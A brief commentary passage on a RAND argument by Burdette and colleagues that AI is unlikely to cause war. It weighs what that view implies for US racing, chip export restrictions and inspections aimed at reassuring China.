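Burdette and his colleagues at RAND argue that AI probably won't lead to war. If they are right, the United States has less need to race out of fear of its rivals, but it also has less to gain by giving up chips or accepting inspections to reassure them. Their argument depends on Beijing remaining unafraid, which is harder to count on when American officials say that China is years behind and, in the same week, tighten the restrictions that keep it there.
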